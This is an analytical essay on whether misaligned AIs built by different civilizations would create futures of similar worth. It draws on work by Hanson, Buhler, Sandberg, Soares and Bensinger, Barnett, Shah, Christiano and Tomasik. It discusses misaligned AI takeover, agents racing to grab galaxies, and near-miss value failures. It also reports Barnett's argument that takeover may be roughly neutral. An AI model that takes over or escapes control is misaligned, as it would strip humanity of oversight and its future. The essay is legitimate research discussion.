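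Moral truth could lead aligned AIs from different civilizations to produce similar futures. If some futures are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks, aliens could discover this as they discover mathematics. But people don't always do what they believe is right. Forethought mentions people who come to believe they ought to give to charity and still don't. If moral beliefs do always motivate people, they may prefer not to learn truths that would conflict with their interests. An aligned AI acts on what its makers would want, so two species could agree completely about right and wrong and their AIs could still produce different futures.

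If there is no such truth, Forethought sees little reason to expect different starting points to converge. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what counts as happiness, which experiences are best and what kinds of brains or computers produce them most efficiently. They would also have to reflect in the same way, for instance by giving simple theories the same weight relative to strong intuitions.

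Moral truth could affect the substitution claim in two ways. If it motivated every intelligent mind that reflected for long enough, an AI with the wrong goals would correct itself, and a lasting takeover by a misaligned AI would be rare. If it motivated only evolved minds, aligned futures would be more alike than misaligned ones, which is the reverse of the claim. Bostrom argues in a 2012 paper that the second case is possible because, even if fully understanding moral facts would motivate anyone, an extremely intelligent AI might lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

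Small differences between makers could matter more as they get richer. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is spending on comfort and y is spending on a project whose returns never diminish. With any budget above 1,000, the best plan is to spend 1,000 on comfort and the rest on the project. The project then gets about 0.1% of a budget of 1,001 and 99.9999% of a budget of a billion. Forethought expects most of the universe's resources to go to wants of this kind if people decide deliberately how to use them. It warns that these wants need not be altruistic, since some people might like to collect galaxies or fill them with shrines to themselves. A want that barely affects what a species does today could therefore determine nearly everything its aligned AI builds.

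Compromise could make aligned futures more alike. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, and a smaller group that wants as much total wellbeing as possible gets all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they could want. Suppose there are ten moral views, and each of two civilizations contains a random five and divides its space equally among them. On average, half the space in one future would go to views that also have a share in the other. If each civilization instead followed a single random view, the chance of a match would be one in ten. But compromise makes the futures more alike in this way only if different species draw on the same ten views.

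### Evolved minds and built minds

If alien civilizations aligned their AIs with their own values, the resulting futures could vary widely and still be closer to what humans want than the futures misaligned AIs would produce. Bostrom's contrast between the familiar motives of evolved aliens and the possibly very strange motives of AIs suggests this. He repeats the contrast in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

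Soares and Bensinger think humans and aliens could plausibly share many values or almost none. They don't find a large overlap plausible between humans and misaligned AIs. They trace humans' concern for strangers to a combination of circumstances. People's success depended on more than their close relatives, they weren't smart enough to calculate what each act of kindness would gain them, and natural selection didn't have time to narrow their concern again. Soares and Bensinger don't know how often other species evolve under such conditions. They note that overlap can be harmful, since a species that cares about the same things as humans might want the opposite outcome, but they guess that it helps on balance.

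Current AIs complicate this ranking because they learn from human writing. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom acknowledged that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model falls between such a copy and a mind built from scratch. If a misaligned AI from Earth kept the human traits it learned, it could have more in common with humans than some evolved aliens would.

Even if the ranking is right, it doesn't show that misaligned AIs are like one another. Suppose the values of evolved aliens are 1 unit away from human values and those of misaligned AIs are 10 units away, all in random directions. When values can vary in many independent ways, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so two minds at the same distance R from humans are about √2 × R from each other. Two alien species would be about 1.4 units apart and two misaligned AIs about 14, so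 the AIs would be much less alike than the aliens.

The misaligned AIs would be close together only if they all lay in roughly the same direction, for example because training everywhere favored the same goal. Even if they were far apart, a human judge who gave no credit to anything more than 5 units away would score all their futures at zero and the aligned aliens' higher. A judge with very fragile values, who gave no credit beyond half a unit, would score both groups at zero. For that judge, a misaligned AI from Earth would be a near substitute for any alien AI, aligned or misaligned.

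## Whether competition for space removes the differences

The AIs that expand fastest will hold the most space. If some values make for faster expansion than others, most settled galaxies will end up with those values, regardless of what the AIs' makers wanted. Strong enough competition could therefore make futures similar even if training and reflection did not, and it could affect aligned and misaligned AIs in the same way.

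### How a frontier selects its settlers

The economist Robin Hanson worked out an early version of this argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He imagines settlers who send small craft called seeds to "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which launches more seeds, and whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. Hanson assumes that the settlers' values vary or can change, that each colony is free to act on its own values, and that settlement has been spreading for a long time.

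Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. Each colony at the front then has N/A successors on average. Suppose this number is 2, so that the front colonies double with every generation. Some of them could launch earlier, before they had built up as many resources, or send their seeds farther and lose more on the way. They would have fewer successors but wouldn't die out, and they would pull ahead of the rest. Their descendants would become the new front, where the same thing could happen again. It stops only when nobody can go faster without dying out. If x is the distance a seed travels and T the time from one landing to the next, the front therefore moves at

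$$w = \max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{N}{A} \ge 1$$

At this speed N equals A, so on average only one of the seeds launched from an oasis founds a new colony. A colony might use up everything within easy reach to launch a million seeds and lose 999,999 of them. If it held back a tenth of its resources to make paperclips or correct heaps, it would launch fewer seeds and its descendants would fall behind.

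Most settled space eventually lies far behind the front. Hanson expects the settlers there to keep their ancestors' preferences, so they would hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilizations. The first settlers' distant descendants would mainly value keeping up, whatever the first settlers valued. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched.

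Hanson presents these assumptions as common but not the only reasonable ones, and the model leaves out collisions between waves from different origins. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) adds that the outcome depends on how strongly settlers coordinate during a crucial era, since colonies that could all commit to a common plan would not have to race.

### Selection within and between civilizations

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler, 2023) generalizes Hanson's idea. Most agents have some reason to spread, but some have more than others. An agent that values spreading for its own sake will probably settle more of space than one that worries about polluting it. The agents with the most resources will therefore tend to have values that favor acquiring resources. Buhler considers this trivially true but is quite uncertain how strong the effect is.

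The effect could act between civilizations, with more expansionist ones gaining more territory, or within one, as groups with different values compete. Buhler expects it to be much stronger within a civilization, unless that civilization locks in its values before competition can shape them.

A lasting AI takeover is one way to fix values early. A misaligned AI that rules its planet alone and preserves its goal has no rivals at home. An aligned AI could fix its makers' values too, but its makers might prefer to keep debating them, or different groups might each have their own AI. In the discussion below the post, Buhler imagines a civilization whose members still control what their AI values. Some want to grab as much space as possible, and others want to expand only if it is safe. The cautious group either loses the race or joins the faster project and gradually loses its place in it for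 slowing it down.

This kind of selection could change aligned futures more than misaligned ones. Two divided civilizations with aligned AIs might both end up controlled by their most expansionist members, while a paperclip maximizer and a pi calculator kept their separate goals. That outcome would be the opposite of the substitution claim.

One commenter guesses that selection is fairly weak within civilizations and extremely weak between them. To this commenter, the people now competing to control advanced AI seem grabbier than average, but not drastically so. Buhler answers that the race for space hasn't started, so its effects wouldn't show yet. Another commenter suggests that values might matter before the race begins. Civilizations that refused to run programs that suffer would fall behind if that were the only route to mature technology, but if there were many routes, they could take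 a different one.

### Settling first and using the space later

Buhler's main reason for doubting that the effect is strong is that agents can settle space first and pursue their values afterwards. Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012, using the example of a civilization that wants to fill star systems with happy people and competes with "Locusts" that only want to spread. The civilization can spread as fast as the Locusts and wait until the most distant galaxies are taken before it creates any happy people.

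Its probes would have to carry instructions for this, but a probe that can navigate between galaxies and build factories already carries an enormous amount of information. Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might add a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which is about four days of travel. The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race can't go on long enough for so small a handicap to decide it. The instructions also need not mutate as DNA does, because a probe can compare several copies and correct the errors.

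Settling other galaxies may take few enough resources to leave plenty for later. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilization like ours might do it. Automated machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would then power the launch of probes, each carrying a 30-gram machine that can copy itself on arrival.

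| Speed of probes | Type of rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Time to gather the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These figures allow for lost probes, with 40 launched toward each galaxy at the highest speed and two at each of the other speeds. If the copying machine weighed 500 tons instead, the launch that takes longest to power would need 11,400 years of energy collection, which is still brief on a cosmic timescale.

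Armstrong and Sandberg also use their design to answer Hanson. Hanson's settlers travel in many short hops, and each new generation is another chance for values to change. If probes instead fly straight to their target galaxy and then spread to its stars, there could be as few as two generations between the home planet and its most distant colony. If a colony had a 1 in 1,000 chance in each generation of starting to value expansion for its own sake, about 0.2% of colonies would have changed after two generations, compared with more than 99.99% after 10,000.

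The design has weak points. Armstrong and Sandberg say that if there were ten times as many large dust grains between galaxies, it would be hard to get beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbors. In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg adds that he and Armstrong had not optimized the design for speed, so groups competing within one civilization might choose a more wasteful one.

But extra speed becomes very expensive near the speed of light. Suppose a civilization turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses. Sandberg shows that the probes then travel at

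$$v = c\sqrt{1 - f^2}$$

where c is the speed of light. Burning 80% of the resources gives about 98% of light speed, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. A civilization willing to burn nearly everything would therefore be only about 2% faster than one that burned four-fifths, and dust and radiation might hold both to a lower limit.

### What a one percent difference in speed is worth

Suppose two civilizations start at the same time from separate places, one expanding at 0.98 of light speed and the other at 0.99. Each fills a growing ball of space whose volume depends on the cube of its speed. Until they meet, the ratio of the two volumes is

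$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.99}\right)^3 \approx 0.97$$

The slower one therefore holds about 97% as much space as the faster one. But Hanson notes that a wave moving at 79% of another's speed would cover only about half as much volume.

Once the two meet, the result depends on how much empty space is left around them. If neither can take what the other has already claimed, the faster one gradually wraps around the slower. With nobody else about, and with enough time, the slower one would end up with a ball of radius

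$$r = D\,\frac{v_s v_f}{v_f^2 - v_s^2} \approx 49D$$

where D is the distance between the two starting points and v<sub>s</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the slower and faster speeds. Sandberg puts the farthest point that anyone starting now could ever reach at about 15 billion light-years away. If the two civilizations start a billion light-years apart and keep up their speeds, they run out of reachable space before the faster one can surround the slower, which gets over 40% of what they take between them. If they start only 100 million light-years apart, the faster one does surround it, and the slower one gets about 3%.

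In a crowded universe, the faster civilization would have no room to do this. If civilizations started about 100 million light-years apart in every direction, a slow one surrounded by faster ones would meet each of them a little short of halfway. It would have only about 1.5% less space than if they all had the same speed.

When two groups start from the same planet, D is zero and the slower group ends up with no territory, because the faster group arrives first everywhere. Sandberg similarly concludes that when two groups of one species race openly, the one with more resources can send a faster probe to every target. This supports Buhler's view that selection is stronger within civilizations than between them.

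Starting dates could easily matter more than speed. If the slower civilization in the example began a million years earlier, it would remain larger for the next 98 million years. Delaying loses little space when rivals are far away. A civilization 100 million light-years from its neighbors would lose about 0.003% of its space if it spent a thousand years deciding what it wanted before launching anything. With the same delay, it could lose everything to a rival on its own planet that launched at once.

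The example also leaves out conflict. Sandberg assumes that nobody can seize claimed resources, partly because the defenders could destroy them first, leaving the invaders with a loss. In a video for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin presents Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy. The analysis finds that known physics strongly favors the defender. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes one reason, that invading ships must carry fuel to slow down and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. If attackers had the advantage, the most warlike values could spread long after all the empty space was claimed.

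The example also leaves out repeated rounds of selection. If the ratio of space held by slower values to space held by faster ones fell by 3% each round, it would be down only about 6% after two rounds, but about 95% after a hundred. Hanson's short hops could produce hundreds of rounds, while Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights might produce only two.

### Agents that only want to spread

Carlsmith discussed the harder version of the problem in a 2025 talk about whether goodness can compete. If an aligned AI and a paperclip maximizer were both burning galaxies to outrun each other, both would gain from an agreement to slow down, because both want some matter left at the end. A locust-like agent would have no reason to sign, since it wants to consume resources as fast as it can. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner.

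Shulman's argument depends on what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for others and differ only in how they use what they win. Carlsmith thinks this may well be false. Locusts would have an edge if burning resources gave them a lasting lead. They would also have an edge if their neighbors had to build huge arsenals to hold them off, because only the neighbors would want those resources for something else.

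Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps. An agent might refuse to lie or attack, might have to protect fragile biological people, or might spend effort on keeping its values from drifting. Shulman's figure of a trillionth covers only the resources needed to carry instructions, so it doesn't address these handicaps. Some of them would affect aligned AIs more than misaligned ones, since a paperclip maximizer doesn't need to protect the people who made it. But a paperclip maximizer also wants to keep its goal and save steel for paperclips, so locusts would have some of the same advantages over it as over aligned AIs.

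Carlsmith considers preventing locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful, although he finds the amount of control this might require frightening. He accepts that even if a civilization restrained its own competitors, it would lose to fully grown locusts from another planet or be drawn into a wasteful arms race with them. He guesses that there are probably no aliens within reach.

### What selection could make alike

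If Shulman is right, competition will mainly make the AIs' behavior more similar. Selection would remove agents with little use for distant galaxies, such as the AI that wants only to preserve one mountain range, but agents with most other goals would remain.

Strong selection could go further and make goals converge. After enough rounds, most settled space would belong to agents that wanted to spread for its own sake. Their futures would probably have similar worth, because nearly all their resources would go to spreading. Colonies with different origins would become equally likely to hold any particular values, since those values would no longer depend on who had sent out the first probes.

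Strong selection requires many generations of colonies that can act independently and whose goals can change. A single AI that preserves its goals and sends probes directly to other galaxies would avoid these conditions, whether it was aligned or not. Strong selection therefore seems unlikely between civilizations that each have one such AI. It is more plausible for a civilization that lets many groups race from the same planet.

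Strong selection would also replace the values of aligned AIs, so the makers' values would have little influence on the distant future even if alignment had succeeded. Suppose a judge scores a galaxy at 100 if it keeps an aligned AI's values, and at 0 if it belongs to a misaligned AI or to agents that only spread. If selection removed those values from 90% of the aligned AI's galaxies, its galaxies would score 10 on average instead of 100. A misaligned AI from Earth would be a near substitute for one built by aliens, but replacing either with an aligned AI would also make much less difference.

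## How much misaligned and alien outcomes are worth

People who write about the long-term future often assign zero value to any galaxies a misaligned AI controls, as the judge in the last example did. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes one prevailing approach to improving the future as avoiding outcomes of roughly zero value, such as human extinction and misaligned AI takeover. If zero is the right value for misaligned AIs from every planet, their futures are worth the same however much their goals differ.

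### How very different futures can tie

The usual argument for valuing misaligned futures at zero is that values multiply rather than add, as in the earlier example of a future that needs ten features to be good. Suppose each feature has an independent one in ten chance of turning up in a future whose builder doesn't care about it. If the features' values added up, misaligned futures would differ in value, since some would have none of the features and others two or three. But if a future without all ten is worthless, only one misaligned future in ten billion is worth anything, and the rest are worth zero whether they contain paperclips or digits of pi.

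A tie of this kind doesn't require the same odds. Let V<sub>E</sub> be the worth of the future that a misaligned AI from Earth creates and V<sub>A</sub> the worth of one that an alien-built AI creates, on a scale where empty space is 0 and the best possible future is 1. The gap between two numbers that aren't negative is never larger than their sum, so if neither future can be worse than empty space,

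$$E\,|V_E - V_A| \le E[V_E] + E[V_A]$$

If the future is worth 0.001 on average under Earth's misaligned AI and 0.0001 under the aliens', the two futures differ in value by at most 0.0011 on average. That is negligible next to an aligned future worth 1, although for someone who had to choose between the two AIs, Earth's would still be ten times better on average. The 0.0011 limit can fail if some futures are worse than empty space, because futures worth 1 and −1 average zero but differ by 2.

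### What different moral standards count

If only pleasure and suffering count, a future matters as long as it contains minds that can feel, whatever other features it lacks. Sotala and Gloor (2017) point out in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that classical utilitarianism treats pleasure and suffering as symmetric, so under it 10<sup>20</sup> miserable lives may be as bad as 10<sup>20</sup> happy lives are good. By this standard, misaligned futures are all worth about zero only if they contain hardly any feeling or if their pleasure and suffering happen to cancel out.

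Another standard counts satisfied preferences, whatever they are for. A paperclip maximizer that gets its paperclips then counts as much as a pi calculator that gets its digits. The value of a future depends on how many agents it contains and how strong their preferences are. A galaxy run by a single paperclip maximizer might count as one satisfied agent, while a galaxy with a trillion separate AIs that all want paperclips might count as a trillion. Two futures in which AIs have the same goal could therefore differ in value far more than two in which they have different goals.

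The case that misaligned AIs from different civilizations would produce futures of about equally little value is strongest if we judge those futures by complex human values, because almost no goal chosen without regard to those values would satisfy them. But if those values are very fragile, a future shaped by AIs aligned with alien values would have about as little value too.

Soares and Bensinger judge futures by an ideal they call cosmopolitan, which includes concern for every kind of mind, even those that don't resemble human minds or care about humans in return. They argue that someone can hold this ideal and still prefer some goals to others. In one of their examples, ant-like aliens are about to wipe out a weaker species called the Fuzzies, and someone with cosmopolitan values would protect the Fuzzies. They also think this concern for all minds, which the ant-like aliens lack, is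 complicated to spell out, so a random species or AI is unlikely to share it exactly.

### Soares and Bensinger's ranking

Their seven grades run from strong utopia, which realizes at least 95% of the future's potential value, to strong dystopia, where something actively works against human values. The grades in between are weak utopia, "pretty good" futures, two grades of "meh" and weak dystopia. The two "meh" grades differ in whether the future contains much conscious experience.

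Soares and Bensinger expect the best results from humans with aligned superintelligence, followed by humans who never build superintelligence, a random alien species that gets what it would want on reflection, and finally a random misaligned AI. They guess that the value drops by a large factor at each step, even excluding aliens who are sadists or who want something like paperclips. Most alien futures would look "pretty good" or "meh" to a human, rather than amazing or terrible.

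They call their numbers very rough, unstable and off-the-cuff, and say they did not use a quantitative model, so the figures are two people's intuitions. They say they published numbers because words like "likely" would be even less informative.

The last place in the ranking supports the view that misaligned AIs would produce futures of similar worth, because Soares and Bensinger expect nine in ten of these AIs to produce "meh" futures with little or no conscious experience. That figure depends heavily on their view of consciousness. They are about 90% confident that, of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs produced at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

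They support this with an imaginary time machine that performs a random series of actions and then checks whether the universe is full of paperclips. If it isn't, the machine resets time and tries another series. The series that finally works would probably include building and defending probes, which an observer might mistake for the plan of a brilliant mind, even though the machine doesn't plan, learn or think. This shows that something could in principle steer the future very effectively without experiencing anything. The example is less informative about real AIs, which can't reset time and have to do some of the things conscious animals do, such as learning and planning.

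Soares and Bensinger's second argument is that an AI might solve the same problems as a human without whatever else happens in a human mind. Suppose all humans silently said "I sneezed" after every sneeze, and this habit was what mattered morally. A dog's sneeze would be no evidence that dogs had the habit too, because they could sneeze for the same reasons as humans without the silent comment. Soares and Bensinger suspect that consciousness came from accidents of human evolution, but they don't set out their full reasons. When they estimate how many alien species are conscious, they allow roughly a one in four chance that their understanding contains huge mistakes.

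They explain that the 90% mostly reflects their confidence in their general view, not variation among individual AIs. This matters when comparing AIs from different planets. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one misaligned AI in 200 is conscious, and a 10% chance that half of them are. An alien-built misaligned AI would then have about a 5% chance of being conscious. If Earth's misaligned AI turned out to be conscious, that would be strong evidence for the second possibility, and the chance for the alien one would rise to about 46%. Being wrong about consciousness would therefore tend to change the value of both futures together.

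### Barnett's case for misaligned AIs

Barnett's 2024 argument starts from the opposite guess about consciousness. Many people think both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may not be rare. Barnett adds that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information, and that sophisticated AIs would probably do the relevant processing too. Soares and Bensinger could reply that octopuses and humans both evolved, so the comparison is weak evidence about minds produced by training.

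Barnett imagines a civilization of conscious paperclip maximizers that feel satisfaction whenever they make another paperclip. Their desire for a paperclip seems no less worthy to Barnett than a person's desire for a luxury watch, and the satisfaction could be valuable in either case even if the object isn't.

Humans also don't do much to fill the universe with happy beings. Few people are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of everyone's wellbeing. Barnett observes that people most often create other conscious creatures to use them, for example by raising animals for meat, and that many want to keep nature as it is even where the land could support more good lives. An aligned AI might serve a small, rich human population, while a misaligned one might leave room for a far larger population of AIs. Barnett concludes that the value of alignment to a total utilitarian is unclear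 and plausibly about neutral.

This conclusion applies under only one standard. Barnett thinks alignment is clearly valuable for people alive now and for anyone who cares about preserving the human species.

The argument about consciousness applies no matter who builds the AI. If it is right, misaligned AIs from Earth and from alien planets might have similarly high value instead of none. They would still be near substitutes for each other, but by a total utilitarian standard they might also be near substitutes for aligned AIs. Barnett also argues that AIs pick up moral concepts from human data, but this applies only to AIs from Earth.

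### Value as a by-product and value on purpose

Greenblatt disagrees with Barnett about where most of the value in a future comes from. He thinks it comes from agents deliberately trying to create good lives, because computers designed for that purpose could produce much more value than minds that happen to be conscious while doing other work.

Suppose working minds produce 1 unit of value per unit of computing power, and minds designed to have wonderful lives produce 1,000. A civilization with one unit of computing power that spends 1% of it on the second kind and the rest on the first produces 10.99 units of value, 10 of them from the 1%. With the same computing power, a paperclip maximizer with conscious workers produces only 1 unit, as does an equally conscious pi calculator from another planet. On Greenblatt's view, then, misaligned AIs are again tied at a low value, even if all of them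 are conscious, unless some of them want to create good lives.

Barnett answers that happiness is just as valuable when someone pursues it selfishly, so an AI that gave itself intense pleasure would also be producing value on purpose. Greenblatt replies that selfish agents would produce much less value, since they have no reason to create more beings like themselves. He also doesn't expect current training to produce AIs that want experiences. Even an AI that seeks reward might not get any pleasure from its reward signal.

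The disagreement depends partly on what training leads AIs to want. If AIs everywhere came to want pleasure for themselves, their futures might be alike and quite good by a utilitarian standard. If this happened on only some planets, an AI's origin would matter a great deal.

### Redrawing values at random

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed the toy model described earlier. In it, an aligned AI gives your value (utilitarianism, if you are a utilitarian) a weight of 1 in 1,000. A misaligned AI redraws its values from a million possible ones and gives yours an expected weight of 1 in 1,000,000.

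Barnett responds that people die and their children's values differ from theirs, so the same reasoning would make the next generation of humans a threat. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, which suggests values can change a lot without AI. Shah agrees that this is somewhat worrying, but expects to have more in common with future humans than with misaligned AIs because humans share much more background with each other.

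Barnett also thinks the model assumes an unusually narrow standard. If you would be happy with any of 100,000 of the million values, not just your own, a misaligned AI's random draw would give about 10% of its weight to values you approve of. If humanity's other values were also a random draw, an aligned AI would give 0.1% to your own value and about 10% of the remaining 99.9% to others you approve of, for a total of about 10.1%. The aligned AI would then be only about 1% better than the misaligned one, compared with a thousand times better by the narrow standard.

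Barnett and Shah also disagree about why anyone becomes a utilitarian. Barnett compares utilitarianism to pyramids, which many civilizations might build because they are simple. "Create lots of good experiences" is also a fairly simple aim. Shah thinks simplicity is only part of the explanation, and that to become utilitarians, humans also need to feel pleasure and pain and to have empathy. Current AIs may lack these. Gradient descent adjusts a network from outside, and the network never receives its training score as an input, so it is hard to see how it could feel the score as pleasure or pain. An animal's brain has to do both the acting and the learning itself, which might be why feelings evolved. Shah gives an explanation along these lines perhaps a 20% chance of being right and calls the number made up.

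Barnett replies that explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, whom some describe as having less emotional empathy. Shah doubts that a pattern among humans can predict much about minds with no such empathy. That doubt seems reasonable, since the pattern is anecdotal and therefore weak evidence even about humans.

The substitution claim depends less on whether misaligned AIs would adopt utilitarianism than on whether they would be equally likely to do so on every planet. If utilitarianism is common because it is simple, alien-built AIs are about as likely to adopt it as AIs built on Earth. If it requires feelings that training doesn't produce, neither group is likely to adopt it. The two groups would differ in worth only if AIs copied such values from their makers, because some species might have nothing like utilitarianism to copy.

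### Good successors

In 2018, Christiano asked which misaligned AIs would be worth handing the universe to. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI 100, a good successor must be worth more than 90.

Christiano warns against confusing whether an AI would create a good future with whether it deserves kind treatment. In his example, an automated PepsiCo might be conscious, and it would then be wrong to torture it, but it wouldn't follow that a universe devoted to its profits was good. He thinks AIs could become very good at seeming sympathetic, which would make the two questions easier to confuse.

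He does think that some misaligned AIs would be good successors, and illustrates this with a deliberately implausible plan. Humans simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilization slightly less advanced than their own, then show its inhabitants the real world and hand over control. If every civilization did this, they would in effect trade places, which seems better than each accepting a 10% risk of extinction. To avoid giving the universe to a ruthless species, humans could first test whether the simulated civilization would make the same offer to someone else. One commenter doubts that anyone could predict an alien society well enough for this, and suggests it might be about as hard as alignment.

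The plan also shows that misaligned AIs can differ in kind. The simulated people would be AIs whose goals were shaped by evolution rather than chosen by their makers. Christiano thinks minds drawn from the same distribution as humanity are especially likely to be good successors. If one civilization built its AI this way and another trained a neural network, the two AIs would not be equally likely to be good successors.

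Christiano guessed that looking for good successors could recover about 25% of the value lost by building a misaligned AI. He was very uncertain and thought more reflection could move the figure down to 0% or above 90%. An average of 25 on his scale could arise in very different ways. If every misaligned AI were worth 25, their worth would converge. If one in four were worth 100 and the rest nothing, two independent misaligned AIs would differ by 37.5 on average, though the odds could still be the same for AIs from every planet.

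Christiano would prefer to build an aligned AI even if a promising successor were available, because that would let people keep thinking before making an irreversible choice.

### Suffering that any goal might cause

An AI that doesn't care about suffering might still cause it. Sotala and Gloor use the term "suffering risk" for outcomes with severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything in Earth's history. They suggest that pain may have evolved because it is a simple way to guide behavior. A superintelligence that needed worker robots might therefore build them to feel pain if that made them work most efficiently, whatever its goal was.

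The workers might have little joy to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that gave its workers everything they needed might have a use for fear but not for play. The amount of suffering would depend on how simple a mind can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

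In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) suggests that AIs, human-inspired or not, may all end up creating suffering inside useful computer programs. In one comparison between settlers from Earth and alien settlers, Tomasik applies the same-odds assumption to suffering, giving rogue AIs from both the same expected harm.

In the essay on AI and future suffering, Tomasik also lists made-up estimates for a rogue AI and for an AI inspired by human values. In arbitrary units, with negative numbers for suffering, they come to the following:

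| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and robot workers | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none listed | −100 |
| Unforeseen ways to enlarge the universe or its computing power | −100 | −70 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | none listed |
| Sadists, and nature preserved or simulated | none listed | −18.2 |
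| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none listed | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The totals are close, but Tomasik says the analysis has huge error bars. The reasons behind the entries are more useful than the totals. For example, human empathy might make experiments less cruel, but humans might also create vast numbers of simulated worlds for fun, some with conscious monsters for players to kill. If Tomasik is right that the two futures contain similar amounts of suffering, someone who cared only about preventing suffering would have little reason to prefer either.

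The first two rows concern means that almost any AI might use, so they support convergence between misaligned AIs. A paperclip maximizer from Earth and a pi calculator from an alien planet would both need workers and science. But the suffering caused by the goals themselves could differ greatly. Tomasik observes that paperclips last a long time and that a finished factory might need only a few intelligent supervisors, whereas an AI whose goal was to keep running complicated simulations would need new computation forever. If workers and experiments cause 100 units of suffering in every galaxy and each AI's goal adds 10, the two futures will contain similar amounts of suffering, but they will differ greatly if one AI's goal adds 10,000.

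Alignment doesn't automatically remove these harms. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that cares only about humans, so it is indifferent to the suffering of its robots. They also describe a classical utilitarian AI in a hurry to settle space. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives, and an AI that took this literally might use workers that suffer if designing better ones would take too long.

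### Near misses

An AI with goals close to human values could produce a worse future than one with completely unrelated goals. An AI that almost shares human values might fill galaxies with human-like minds and then treat them badly, whereas a paperclip maximizer has no particular reason to create such minds. Tomasik imagines designers who want an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people. The AI leaves out some details to save computing power, and the simulated people develop mental disorders or go mad in their strange surroundings. Tomasik expects the risk to be highest when designers can get an AI's goals close to human values but can't keep the AI under control.

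Sotala and Gloor discuss a similar failure under the name "flawed realization". An AI might learn values from history and give too much weight to the wrong ones. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper sexual dreams and thought avoiding these mattered more than relieving pain. An AI that learned such a value too well could enforce it across many galaxies.

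A simple curve shows how this could happen. Let s measure how close an AI's goals are to its makers' values, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the AI devotes a share s of its resources to minds its makers would care about. Of those minds, a share s² live well and the rest suffer just as intensely. The value of the future is then

$$W(s) = s\cdot s^2 - s(1-s^2) = 2s^3 - s$$

The outcome's value is 0 when the goals are unrelated. As their similarity, s, increases, the value falls to about −0.27 at s = 0.41, returns to 0 at about s = 0.71, and reaches 1 when the goals are identical. The exact curve is invented, but any curve will dip below zero if an AI learns to create minds whose welfare matters before it learns to treat them well.

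The traits a misaligned AI picks up from its makers can therefore make its future better or worse. If it keeps most of what humans value, its future may be much better than one full of paperclips. If it keeps an interest in human-like minds but not the concern for how they feel, the paperclips would be better. It could also keep the wrong human traits, as some models did when they praised dictators after training on insecure code. Tomasik notes that humans are more empathetic and more sadistic than most AIs would be.

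A small error might be enough to cause the worst kind of near miss. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that has a full account of human values and tries to maximize them. If an accident reversed the sign of its goal, the AI would try to minimize those values instead. They cite Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete account of human values, so that a reversed sign wouldn't make it pursue anything worse than death. A civilization that took this precaution would have different odds of this kind of disaster from one that didn't, even if their AIs failed equally often.

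How near misses affect the comparison with alien-built AIs depends on whose suffering counts. If only human-like minds count, an alien near miss is almost harmless, because the badly treated minds it would fill space with are alien. A misaligned AI from Earth would then be riskier than an alien one, but also more likely to produce something good. If all suffering counts equally, an AI that nearly shares the values of a hive-dwelling species could be as terrible as one that nearly shares human values. The two AIs would have the same expected worth if both civilizations came equally close to alignment and their people could suffer equally.

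However, aliens may not be able to suffer. Soares and Bensinger think it is two or three times more likely that few advanced alien species are conscious than that many are. If few are, an alien near miss would usually fill space with copies of creatures that feel nothing, while a near miss from Earth could fill it with people who are suffering.

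## What an AI takeover costs if aliens would settle the same space

If a pandemic killed everyone on Earth, aliens might eventually reach the galaxies that humans would have settled. A misaligned AI that expanded from Earth would probably get there first and keep the aliens out. A takeover could therefore be worse than extinction by pandemic, even if the AI's future was worth nothing and caused no suffering.

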